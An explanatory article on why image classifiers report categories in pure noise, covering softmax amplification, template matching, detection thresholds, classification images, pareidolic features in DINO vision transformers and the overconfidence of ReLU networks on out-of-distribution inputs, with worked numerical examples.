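# Spurious detections in neural network classifiers: how weak evidence for a category in noise is amplified

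## What is a spurious detection, and how does a classifier come to make one?

In computer vision, a spurious detection is a report of a category that is not in the image, such as a face in a coffee stain, a bird in a cloud, or a vertical bar in a square of random dots. A neural network that has learned to recognise birds computes a bird score for every image, including random noise, and that score is seldom exactly zero. The score is usually too small to have any consequences, but under some conditions it grows until the system gives the same output as it would if a bird were there.

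Both classifiers and detectors make such reports. A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, while a detector reports whether a category appears in an image and often where. *Object Detection*, by Amit, Felzenszwalb and Girshick, defines the detector's task as finding all instances of one or several known classes and reporting at least the location of each. Both systems compute scores, so the same arithmetic explains much of what goes wrong in either.

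### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a block of numbers. In an example from Stanford's *Image Classification* (2025), a colour image of 800 by 600 pixels consists of 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using sometimes millions of labelled images, until the outputs agree with the labels.

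In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described image networks of 10 to 30 such layers. Units near the input respond to edges and corners, those in the middle respond to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last few layers respond to whole buildings or trees.

The final layer produces one raw score per category, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

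$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here s_k is the logit for category k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the categories. Johnson (2022), in the University of Michigan lecture *Linear Classifiers*, works through an example with three categories and a photograph of a cat. The logits are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The label is the category with the highest probability, so the classifier wrongly labels the photograph "car".

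Because of the exponential step, the car probability is nearly seven times the cat probability, even though the car logit is only 1.9 higher. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) describes this as an amplification, in which scores of the same order of magnitude can end up several orders of magnitude apart. Only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, so raising or lowering every logit in Johnson's example by ten would leave the probabilities unchanged. A probability of 0.87 for "car" therefore means that the evidence for a car was stronger than the evidence for the other two categories, but it could still have been weak.

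A classifier may also label noise because it has no other answer available. *Object Recognition*, a chapter of the MIT textbook *Foundations of Computer Vision* by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, sets out the usual assumptions that the set of categories is fixed and that each image contains exactly one of them. The probabilities must therefore sum to one whatever the image contains, and a square of random dots gets a label just as a photograph does, unless the designers add a category for "none of these". The chapter also gives an alternative for images that may deserve several labels. A separate function (a sigmoid) gives each category its own probability, and the probabilities need not sum to one, so they can all be low at once.

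### Category evidence as a match with a template

The simplest classifier has no intermediate layers and computes its scores directly from the pixels, as s = Wx + b, where x is the list of pixel values, W is a table of weights with one row per category, and b is the list of biases. Johnson points out that each row of W has as many entries as the image has numbers, so the row can be rearranged and viewed as an image. This image is a template that the classifier matches against the input. Each category has only one template, and the horse template in the lecture has two heads because it has to match all the horses in the training set.

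Category evidence is anything in an image that raises the score for a category, whether or not a person would see the category there. A linear classifier computes it by multiplying each pixel by the template weight in the same position and adding up the results. This is the dot product of the image and the template, and it amounts to correlating the two. A nine-pixel example shows what happens when the image is noise. The category is "vertical bar", and each pixel value is the brightness above or below mid-grey.

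```
   template             noise patch

  -1   2  -1          0.4   1.1  -0.7
  -1   2  -1         -1.2   0.3   0.9
  -1   2  -1          0.2   0.8  -0.5
```

The top row contributes −0.4 + 2.2 + 0.7 = 2.5, the middle row 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.9, and the bottom row −0.2 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 1.9, for a total score of 5.3. A perfect bar, with pixels equal to the template itself, would score 18. So this patch holds a bit less than a third of the evidence that a perfect bar would, even though no bar produced it, because its middle column happened to be brighter than its sides.

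The patch is ordinary noise. If each pixel is an independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the scores of noise patches have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √18, or about 4.2. Half of them are positive, and about one in ten is higher than 5.3. The score also grows with contrast because, as Johnson notes, multiplying an image by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant if the bias is ignored. At double the contrast, the same patch would score 10.6 without looking any more like a bar.

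The final layer of a deep network computes the same sum as the linear classifier, but over the previous layer's activations, so the template is a pattern of features instead of pixels.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A detector compares the score for a category with a threshold and reports the category when the score is higher. This method is older than neural networks. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Matched filtering* (2018) presents it as the way to find a known signal in random noise, with the correlation between the input and the signal serving as the score. The detector can miss a signal that is there, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't.

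The false-alarm rate is the share of inputs without the category on which the detector reports it. For the nine-pixel example one can calculate it. TU Berlin's *Detection of Known Signals in AWGN* (the letters stand for additive white Gaussian noise) gives the false-alarm probability as Q(γ / σ√E) and the probability of detecting a real signal as Q((γ − E) / σ√E). In these formulas γ is the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the noise, E the sum of the squared template values (18 here), and Q(x) the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With σ = 1, and with real bars that carry the same noise on top, the results are these:

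| Threshold | Noise patches reported as bars | Real bars missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 15 | 0.02% | 24% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and no setting eliminates both. Only a stronger signal or weaker noise can reduce both at once, because performance in these formulas depends only on the ratio of signal to noise. Researchers set the threshold according to which error matters more for their purpose. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) ran face detectors on 5,000 images of random noise and counted every report with a confidence above 10 per cent. This lenient setting suits a study of weak responses, and a much stricter one would have produced a lower count from the same images.

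A detector that reports locations repeats the comparison many times. Amit and colleagues observe that an image typically contains few objects but a very large number of places and sizes at which they could occur. The nine-pixel template fits into a 100 by 100 pixel image in 9,604 positions. If that image is pure noise and the threshold is 9, the expected number of false reports is about 163. Raising the threshold to 15 reduces this to about two, but the detector then misses a quarter of the real bars. A false-alarm rate that is very low per patch can therefore still produce a false alarm in nearly every image.

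Measuring the rate requires inputs whose contents are not in dispute, and people can often disagree about ordinary photographs. One example in the MIT chapter is a toy car, and another is a car carved from a watermelon. It is debatable whether either is a car, and whether a system that reports a car there has made a mistake like any other. Null inputs, such as white noise or a patch of a single colour, avoid this problem because they certainly contain no instance of the category. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, made null inputs from photographs of face-like objects by replacing the face-like region with its average colour, which removes all structure. In a separate control, they cut the region into an 8 × 8 grid and shuffled the tiles, which keeps colours and local texture but destroys the arrangement.

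The bar template above scores exactly zero on a patch of one colour because its weights sum to zero. A trained network's weights need not sum to zero, and its biases also add to the scores, so the network can score one category above the rest even on an empty image.

### The human parallel

People make similar spurious detections, and researchers often compare them with those of classifiers. Pareidolia is the perception of a meaningful pattern, most famously a face, in a random or ambiguous stimulus. Psychiatrists once considered it an early symptom of psychosis, but Hamilton and colleagues cite later work that found it in healthy adults, infants and rhesus monkeys. Their model of pareidolia is similar to the nine-pixel example: a random process generates images, and a matching process compares each image with a template.

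The parallel with human pareidolia has limits. Hamilton and colleagues collected five thousand photographs of objects in which people see faces, and found that detectors trained only on human faces mostly failed to detect them. A person who sees a face in an electrical outlet also knows that nobody is there. Chen and colleagues stress that seeing a face-like arrangement is separate from judging what it belongs to, a distinction that a category label alone cannot express. "Pareidolia" is therefore a convenient name for a resemblance between outputs, but it doesn't explain what happens inside a network.

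### Three routes from a weak response to an apparent detection

A score of 5.3 is weak evidence for a bar, since a real bar would score 18, but it can still become an apparent detection in a single pass through the network, through repeated changes to the image, or through selection and averaging over many samples.

In a single pass, the image doesn't change, so any amplification comes from the network's own computation. Suppose a classifier uses the bar score of 5.3 as a logit, and its two other categories score 1.0 and −2.0 on the same noise. Softmax then gives "bar" a probability of about 99 per cent. This probability is high because the other two scores are much lower, not because the evidence for a bar has become stronger. In a deep network, the layers before the softmax can also amplify or suppress a trace of a category in the noise.

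Repeated changes to the image can also amplify weak evidence. In gradient ascent on the image, someone computes which small change to the pixels would most raise a chosen score, makes that change, and repeats the process on the result. Mordvintsev and colleagues gave the example of a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. Each round makes it look more like a bird, which strengthens the network's response in the next round, until a detailed bird appears. This technique became famous as DeepDream. Related methods produce adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly and deliberately to make a classifier mislabel them.

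For the nine-pixel patch, the best change is to add the template itself. Adding a tenth of the template raises the score by 1.8, and after four such steps the score is 12.5, enough to pass a threshold of 12. The steps also make the middle column brighter by 0.8 and the side columns darker by 0.4, so the patch now contains a faint bar. The network detects a bar that the changes added, so the detection is wrong only when applied to the original noise.

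Selection and averaging act on the collection of images and leave each image unchanged. Out of 1,000 noise patches, about 17 will score above 9 on the bar template by chance. If someone keeps only those 17, the detector finds a bar in every remaining patch. Averaging them makes the false bar clearer, because the random differences between patches tend to cancel while the feature that got them selected, a bright middle column between darker sides, remains. The average looks like a bar even though the patches are pure noise, because the template determined which patches were kept.

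## Why does a network find traces of a category in pure noise?

Noise patches score zero on average against the nine-pixel bar template, with a standard deviation of √18. The same calculation applies to a template of any size, and it explains why a classifier with many categories finds a trace of at least one of them in almost every noise image.

### How a template scores on white noise

Let σ be the standard deviation of the pixel values in white noise, which are independent and have a mean of zero. A pixel with template weight w_i then contributes a product with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²w_i². The variances of independent quantities add up, so the score also has a mean of zero, and its standard deviation is

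$$\sigma \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_d^2} = \sigma \lVert w \rVert$$

Here d is the number of pixels and ‖w‖ is the length of the template. If the pixel values follow a normal distribution, the score does too. For other kinds of white noise the score is still close to normal, as long as many pixels contribute to it.

Leaving the bias aside, half of all noise images therefore contain positive evidence for any given category. The larger the image, the weaker this evidence is compared with a real match. An image of d pixels that has the same contrast as the noise and matches the template perfectly scores √d standard deviations above the noise average. For nine pixels that is three standard deviations, and about one noise image in 740 scores at least as high. For 28 by 28 pixels it is 28 standard deviations, which noise never reaches in practice.

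But a classifier compares many templates with the same image. If it has 1,000 templates of equal length that don't overlap (the dot product of any two is zero), their scores on white noise are independent, and the highest score is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. With 100 templates the average is 2.5, and with ten it is 1.5. Any particular category rarely scores more than 3 standard deviations above zero, but on about 74 per cent of noise images at least one of the 1,000 does.

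Real classifiers depart from these assumptions. Templates for similar categories, such as two breeds of dog, overlap, so their scores rise and fall together and the highest of 1,000 scores is somewhat lower. Longer templates have more widely spread scores, so they produce the highest score more often. In a deep network, the final layer works on activations instead of pixels. In many networks these activations are never negative, so they don't average zero over many noise images. Each category's score then has one part that is the same for every noise image and another that varies from image to image. If the constant part for one category is far above the rest, that category scores highest on nearly every noise image.

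How often a network detects a category in noise also depends on the kind of noise. In Hamilton and colleagues' model of pareidolia, each image is a sum of fixed patterns with random weights, and each weight has its own variance. A linear template gives strong scores more often when the patterns with the largest variance resemble it. White noise spreads its variance evenly over all patterns, so it favours no template. The model predicts that false faces are most common in images of intermediate complexity, and Hamilton and colleagues found this peak in both people and face detectors. A test on white noise alone may therefore underestimate how often a detector responds to clouds or textures.

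### How averaging noise recovers a template

Averaging can reveal a template that nobody knows in advance, just as averaging high-scoring noise patches brought out the bar. A researcher shows a system many noise images, sorts them by the label the system gives, and averages each group. The result is a classification image. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019), Borji and Lin credit Ahumada with introducing the technique to the study of human vision in 1996.

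For a linear template, the method works because the score depends only on the component of each noise image that points along the template. Among images with a positive score, this component averages about 0.8σ. The rest of each image is independent of the score and averages to zero. With σ = 1, the average of all nine-pixel patches that score above zero has values of about 0.38 in the middle column and about −0.19 in the side columns, which is a faint copy of the bar template.

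The copy emerges only after many trials, because the leftover noise in an average of n images shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, sorting by the sign of the score shifts a typical pixel of the average by only about 0.03σ. The leftover noise shrinks to the size of this shift once a group has about 1,200 images.

Experimenters can also add a faint real signal to the noise. With two possible signals and two possible responses, Borji and Lin give the classification image as

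$$c = (\bar n^{12} + \bar n^{22}) - (\bar n^{11} + \bar n^{21})$$

where each term is an average of noise patterns, the first number in the superscript is the signal shown, and the second is the response. Separating the trials by signal keeps the signal itself out of the result. With pure noise, the formula reduces to the average of the images that got response 2 minus the average of those that got response 1.

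Such pure-noise experiments were first done on people. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, showed observers unstructured white noise. In one experiment the observers firmly believed they saw the letter S, and in another they believed they saw a smile on a face. The researchers then used the responses to reconstruct the images in memory that, in their account, the observers had matched against the noise.

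People are harder to measure than networks because their answers also vary for internal reasons. Ahumada models a human observer as a linear classifier whose bias shifts randomly from trial to trial. If the variance of this internal noise is g² times the variance that comes from the image, the image accounts for 1/(1 + g²) of the variation in the decision. At g² = 1, that is one half, and the recovered template is correspondingly fainter. A trained classifier normally has no such internal noise and can process far more images. Borji and Lin ran a million small images through a large network in about two minutes.

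### What noise recovered from earlier image classifiers

Borji and Lin's 2019 experiments concern the classifiers of that time. Their main test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. They trained a small convolutional network, in which units apply the same small template at every position in the image, until it labelled 99.2 per cent of test digits correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise, and they had begun to look like digits after about 10,000 images.

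Borji and Lin measured how much information the averages held by using them as templates to classify real test images. Each image got the label of the average that gave the highest dot product with it. They repeated the test on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). In some runs they replaced white noise with structured noise, made by randomly combining striped patterns whose statistics came from training images.

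| Test images | Noise (one million images) | Correct labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White | 25.8% | 10% |
| MNIST | Structured | 35.5% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Structured | 41.2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | White | 23.7% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Structured | 21.7% | 10% |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 network | Structured | 0.18% | 0.1% |

The results with structured noise are weaker evidence about the networks, because this noise already contains traces of the training images. The same applies to a test in which Borji and Lin generated images with faint digit shapes and needed only about 100 to get recognisable averages. The ImageNet result is weak for other reasons. The networks had learned from images of 224 by 224 pixels but received noise at 32 by 32, and several of the seven scored no better than chance.

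How much an average looked like its category was also a poor measure of how much information it held about that category. On MNIST, the averages from a linear classifier didn't look like digits, yet using them as templates labelled 47.6 per cent of the test digits correctly, compared with 25.8 per cent for the recognisable averages from the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the averages didn't look like their categories either, but they still performed well above chance.

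In a different experiment, Borji and Lin tested the method on a bias whose location they knew. They added a small x-shaped patch to the top-left corner of half the zeros in the MNIST training set and relabelled those zeros as ones. A network trained on this set labelled every zero with the patch as a one. Its classification images showed a strong response where the patch had been, even though white noise contains neither zeros nor patches. The method had therefore detected a feature that the network used.

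### Why a recovered template doesn't imply a confident detection

A classification image shows that a network consistently favours a category when the noise leans towards a certain pattern, but it doesn't show how confident the network was, because the noise images are sorted only by label. Dividing all the logits of a ten-category classifier by 100 would move the softmax probabilities close to one tenth but leave every label, and therefore every average, unchanged. In practice, Borji and Lin found that weighting the noise images by the network's confidence, or keeping only those above a confidence threshold, didn't significantly change the averages.

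They also measured how strongly the recovered templates affected the MNIST network. When they mixed a digit's average with fresh noise in equal parts, the network gave the intended label 20.7 per cent of the time, about twice the chance level. When the average made up 80 per cent of the mixture, this rose to 66.6 per cent. An average over many noise images is much stronger evidence for the digit than a typical noise image.

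A classification image can also fail to show a bias. The averages of all the groups, weighted by group size, add up to the average of all the noise images, which is plain grey. If the network assigns nearly all the noise to one category, the average for that category must also be close to plain grey. This may explain an odd result on MNIST, where the network labelled most of the noise as 8. When Borji and Lin fed the averages back into the network, it misclassified only the average for 8.

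For a category that noise triggers very often, counting labels is therefore more informative than averaging. With structured noise, the Fashion-MNIST network labelled 48 per cent of a million images as bags and only three as sandals. Among the ImageNet networks, ResNet152 never used 564 of its 1,000 categories, and GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each gave all million images a single label. If the templates were independent and of equal length, each ImageNet category would have received about 1,000 images. The counts suggest that the fixed part of the score decided most of the labels, and that the match with the particular noise image mattered much less.

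### Networks and people on the same noise

Borji and Lin found that the averages from their convolutional network looked like digits to people, and suggested on that basis that such networks share mechanisms with human vision. In *Superstitious Perception*, Laflamme and Enns (2019) compared people and networks more directly by having people and a convolutional network detect an assigned target in white noise. The human data came from both an active strategy, which engages deliberate control, and a passive one, in which participants let their perception unfold. Laflamme and Enns set the network's threshold so that its false-alarm rate matched the human rate under each strategy.

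People's false alarms correlated with the evidence for the target in the noise under the passive strategy but not under the active one. Laflamme and Enns concluded that participants using the active strategy relied mainly on signals from their own memory. The network's answers were closer to those of the passive participants. The network was AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, according to Laflamme's 2017 thesis, *Superstitious perception in humans and convolutional neural networks*, on which the study was based. The network's classification images resembled the human ones, but its answers were more consistent than people's. Changing its false-alarm rate did not reproduce the difference between the two human strategies.

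The parallel between networks and people therefore seems to hold best when the image determines people's answers. A person can report a target even when nothing in the noise supports it, while a network like AlexNet computes its scores from the image and its fixed weights. Any difference between the network's answers to two noise images must therefore come from the images. The classification images were rather fragile. When Laflamme and Enns rounded the network's weights to four decimal places, the target shape remained but became noticeably less clear.

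### A fixed pattern in the features of newer networks

A network can respond to noise consistently even if it has no categories. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers that learn from images without labels. These models cut an image into square patches and compute a list of features for each patch. The study is a recent preprint. It concerns internal features, not category labels, so it doesn't show how often a classifier would report a bird or a face in noise.

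Lin and colleagues tested three generations of models, DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. They gave each model a white-noise image of 448 by 448 pixels and collected the features that its last layer uses to compare patches of the image. They then calculated the directions in which these features varied most from patch to patch. Each patch has a coefficient c along each direction, and placing one direction's coefficients on the grid of patches produces a map. The pixels are independent and the patches don't overlap, so any spatial pattern in the map must come from the model.

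To detect such patterns, Lin and colleagues used Moran's I, a standard measure of whether neighbouring places have similar values:

$$I = \frac{N}{M} \cdot \frac{\sum_{a,b} m_{ab}\, c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^2}$$

N is the number of patches, m_ab is 1 if patches a and b share an edge and 0 otherwise, and M is the sum of all the m_ab. The value of I approaches 1 when neighbours have similar coefficients and is close to 0 when there is no spatial structure. Lin and colleagues counted a direction as coherent if I was at least three standard units (of 1/√N) above the value expected by chance. With 784 patches, the threshold is about 0.11. They tested the directions in order of decreasing variance, stopped at the first one that failed, and called the space spanned by the earlier ones the pareidolic subspace. It had 62 directions in the Base-size DINOv2 model and 13 in the Base-size DINOv3 model. The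 maps showed weak gradients in DINO, patterns aligned with the grid in DINOv2, and smooth waves across the whole image in DINOv3.

A second measure, the pareidolia index κ, captures how much of the response is the same for every noise image. Lin and colleagues fed a model eight different noise images, subtracted the average over patches from each response, and computed

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle \bar R_{1-4},\, \bar R_{5-8} \rangle}{\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \lVert R_i \rVert^2}$$

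The numerator is the dot product of the average response to the first four images and the average response to the last four. The denominator is the average squared size of a response. An index of 1 means that the model responds identically to all noise, and 0 means that its response changes completely from one image to the next. For the Base-size models, the index and the later results were as follows:

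| Model | κ on noise | Share of feature variance in the subspace, on photographs | Objects found | Objects found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | Small | 68.7% | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 53%, in 8% of the directions | 47.7% | 65.4% |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 65%, in 2% of the directions | 42.5% | 68.1% |

The variance shares matter because some methods find objects by grouping patches with similar features, without further training. If most of the difference between two patches lies in the pareidolic subspace, the grouping follows the model's own pattern instead of the objects. The last two columns show how often one such method, TokenCut, drew a box that sufficiently overlapped a real object in the training and validation photographs of the VOC07 data set. With uncorrected features, TokenCut did much worse on DINOv2 and DINOv3 than on the older DINO.

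Lin and colleagues then multiplied the features' coordinates in the subspace by a constant between 0 and 4. Smaller values steadily improved object discovery, with most of the gain between 1 and 0.5, while values above 1 made it worse. The information about objects was therefore still in the features. The correction that they propose, Pareidolic Subspace Calibration, needs a single noise image and no training. It multiplies the coordinate along each direction j of the subspace by

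$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{median variance of the directions outside the subspace}}{\text{variance of direction } j}}$$

with both variances measured on the noise image. After this step, the subspace directions have no more variance on noise than a typical other direction.

The correction improved all six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models on all nine data sets. The largest gains were 31.7 percentage points in object discovery, 30.2 points in finding the most conspicuous object in an image, and 59.9 points in separating a moving object from its background in video. Scaling down an equal number of randomly chosen directions didn't help, so the gain depended on choosing the directions that noise had revealed. The correction made no difference when Lin and colleagues trained another layer on DINOv3's features to classify or segment images. The fixed pattern thus harms methods that compare the features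 directly, but a trained layer can compensate for it.

In an experiment that came closer to a spurious detection, Lin and colleagues ran TokenCut on 50 new white-noise images. With DINOv2, it drew the same box in the top-left corner on 46 of them, and with DINOv3 it drew the same box on all 50. With DINO, the boxes varied with the noise. TokenCut always splits an image into two groups of patches, so it gives an answer even when there is nothing to find, like a classifier without a "none of these" category. Its consistency with DINOv3 came from the fixed pattern, so it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence was.

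The training objective appears to be the cause. DINO learns by matching its summaries of different crops of the same image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use a patch-level loss, which trains them to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Across 24 models from 11 families, κ in the last layer ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 without a patch-level loss and from 0.48 to 0.96 with one. These models differed in other ways too, so Lin and colleagues trained two small models from scratch that differed only in the loss. The model with the patch-level loss had a much higher κ within ten rounds of training and ended 5.6 points lower in object discovery. They also continued training an existing model without its patch-level loss. Its κ fell, and it ended 8.4 points higher in object discovery than an otherwise identical run that kept the loss.

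Lin and colleagues explain this by analogy with people, who report seeing faces or letters in about a third of pure-noise images when they expect to see them. On their account, a model that must predict hidden patches learns strong expectations about what patches contain, which then show up when the input is noise. The training experiments support the link with the loss but don't test this explanation. When they added DINOv3's pattern to DINO's features, object discovery fell to DINOv3's level, but it fell just as far when they shuffled the pattern's positions, so the drop came from the amount of variance the pattern took up and didn't depend on its coherent shape.

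A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is position. Patches in the same place on different noise images share only their position, so a response that recurs across those images must depend on it. Lin and colleagues compared their correction with an existing method that removes the directions from which a linear regression can predict a patch's position. On the Base-size DINOv3 model, the existing method raised object discovery from 42.5 to 56.0 per cent, about half the gain from their correction.

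## How can one pass through the network turn a weak trace into a confident answer?

When a white-noise image is compared with 1,000 independent templates of equal length, the best match scores on average about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Whether this chance match becomes a confident answer depends on the size of the logits entering the softmax.

### The softmax with 1,000 categories

Suppose that one category has a logit of 3.2 and the other 999 all have a logit of zero. The leading category then has a probability of

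$$P = \frac{e^{3.2}}{e^{3.2} + 999} = \frac{24.5}{1023.5} \approx 2.4\%$$

This is nearly 25 times the probability of any other category, but far too low to count as a detection. Doubling all the logits keeps the categories in the same order but raises the lead to 6.4 and the probability to about 38 per cent. Doubling them again raises the lead to 12.8 and the probability to about 99.7 per cent.

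| Lead over all other categories | Probability, 10 categories | Probability, 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 73% | 2.4% |
| 6.4 | 98.5% | 38% |
| 12.8 | 99.998% | 99.7% |

With ten categories, even the smallest of these leads looks fairly confident.

The example overstates the leading category's probability because it sets all the other logits to zero. On real noise the other logits vary too, and the second-best of 1,000 independent templates is on average only about 0.3 standard deviations behind the best. Two doublings widen this gap to 1.2, which would keep the leading category below 77 per cent even if the other 998 were removed. At this scale, chance alone seldom produces near-certainty. A confident answer on noise requires either larger logits or a category that the fixed part of the score already puts well ahead.

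Larger logits can come from higher contrast in the image or from larger weights. In a deep network, the effect of the weights compounds. If each of ten layers strengthens a trace by a fifth, it ends up 6.2 times as strong, and if each layer weakens it by a fifth, only about a tenth of it remains.

Training pushes the scale upwards. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss keeps shrinking as the correct category's lead grows and never reaches zero, so training rewards larger leads even on images that the network already labels correctly. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied through their outputs, reports that the median lead over the runner-up on ordinary images was 14.4 for a CIFAR-10 network and 8.3 for a network with 200 categories. The second network's median top probability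 was 0.9996. Leads varied widely, and on CIFAR-100 a tenth of the images had a lead below 0.7 while another tenth had one above 15. Trained networks can therefore easily produce leads large enough for near-certainty, but these figures don't measure how often noise produces them.

### Relative evidence and a closed list

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall level, which can be informative. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019), an MNIST network had higher average logits on digits it classified correctly than on inputs it got wrong, which included random noise. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, compared confidence and the largest logit as ways to reject 5,879 photographs that they had checked contained none of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They set each threshold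 so that 95 per cent of ImageNet images passed. With a vision transformer, about 52 per cent of the unrelated photographs passed the confidence threshold and 38 per cent passed the largest-logit threshold, averaged over the types of object.

A classifier with a fixed list of categories must also label images that contain nothing. In Sun and Lampert's *KS(conf)* (2018), the ImageNet network VGG19 labelled a completely black image "web site" and a pattern of random noise "tennis ball".

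*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested a network that could decline to answer. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 images to predict the reward for each possible action. The reward was +1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network ignored the image, its best prediction would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for naming any one of the ten categories and 0 for abstaining, so it would abstain. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predictions moved towards these values and the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data.

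The other option is to add a "none of these" category. *SPOOF* (2025) includes tests of ImageNet classifiers retrained to put fooling images in such a category. A network learns this category from examples, like any other, so it may not recognise a kind of empty image that the examples didn't cover.

### Why confidence can grow without limit

The doubling in the softmax example can continue indefinitely, and a theorem about ReLU networks rests on the same idea. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input x, multiplying all its values by a large enough factor α brings the network's confidence as close to 1 as one likes:

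$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k P(k \mid \alpha x) = 1$$

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network is a chain of multiplications and additions, which reduces to a single linear classifier, s = Vx + a. Because the units have finitely many combinations of states, the input space divides into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

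Increasing α moves the input along a straight line away from zero. This line can't leave a region and come back later, because the region would then have to contain the stretch in between as well. With only finitely many regions to pass through, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, the lead of the best category b over any other category j is

$$\alpha\,(v_b - v_j)\cdot x + (a_b - a_j)$$

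where v_b and v_j are the rows of V for the two categories. The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to α, so every lead grows without limit and softmax drives the probability of b towards 1.

The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical, since two categories with identical rows could stay tied forever. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost any input" excludes only the rare directions in which the two best categories tie exactly. The result covers networks with convolutional layers, pooling and residual shortcut connections, but not those with smooth activation functions or attention layers, which aren't piecewise linear.

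Softmax alone doesn't cause this behaviour. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks assign almost equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from the training examples. These networks compute their scores from the distances between the input and stored examples. Each example's contribution shrinks towards zero as the input moves away, so all the logits approach the same value.

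Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so images can't be scaled up without limit. To test how much scaling is needed in practice, they multiplied uniform random noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. They then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range and checked how often the confidence was still above 95 per cent.

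| Network trained on | Median factor needed | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Valid images can thus produce the same overconfidence, but the clipped images are no longer plain noise. A factor of 8.1 raises every value above about 12 per cent of the maximum to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white image with darker specks. The researchers also searched for a factor that made the network confident. The experiment shows that such images are easy to construct, but it doesn't show how confident a network is on unadjusted noise.

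### Measured confidence on unadjusted noise

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to classifiers trained on small images. Their MNIST network had three fully connected layers of 256 units. Its average confidence was 91 per cent on noise from a normal distribution, compared with 86 per cent on the digits it misclassified.

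Hein and colleagues used a different kind of noise. They made half of their images by shuffling the pixels of training images and the other half from uniform noise. They then blurred every image and stretched it to full contrast, which produces soft blotches instead of fine grain.

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image. An AUROC of 50 per cent means that confidence does not separate real images from noise.

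| Study | Training images | Noise | Mean confidence on noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | MNIST | Normal | 91% | 90% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | MNIST | Uniform | 83% | 99% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-10 | Normal | 77% | 97% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-100 | Normal | 77% | 88% |
| Hein and colleagues | MNIST | Blurred | 46% | 99.8% |
| Hein and colleagues | SVHN | Blurred | 72% | 94% |
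| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Blurred | 83% | 83% |
| Hein and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | Blurred | 61% | 67% |

The MNIST network's confidence on uniform noise averaged 83 per cent, but it was even more confident on nearly all real digits, so a high threshold would exclude most of that noise. The CIFAR-100 network of Hein and colleagues was less confident on noise, but its confidence on real images was also low, so a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the real images also accepted 93 per cent of the noise.

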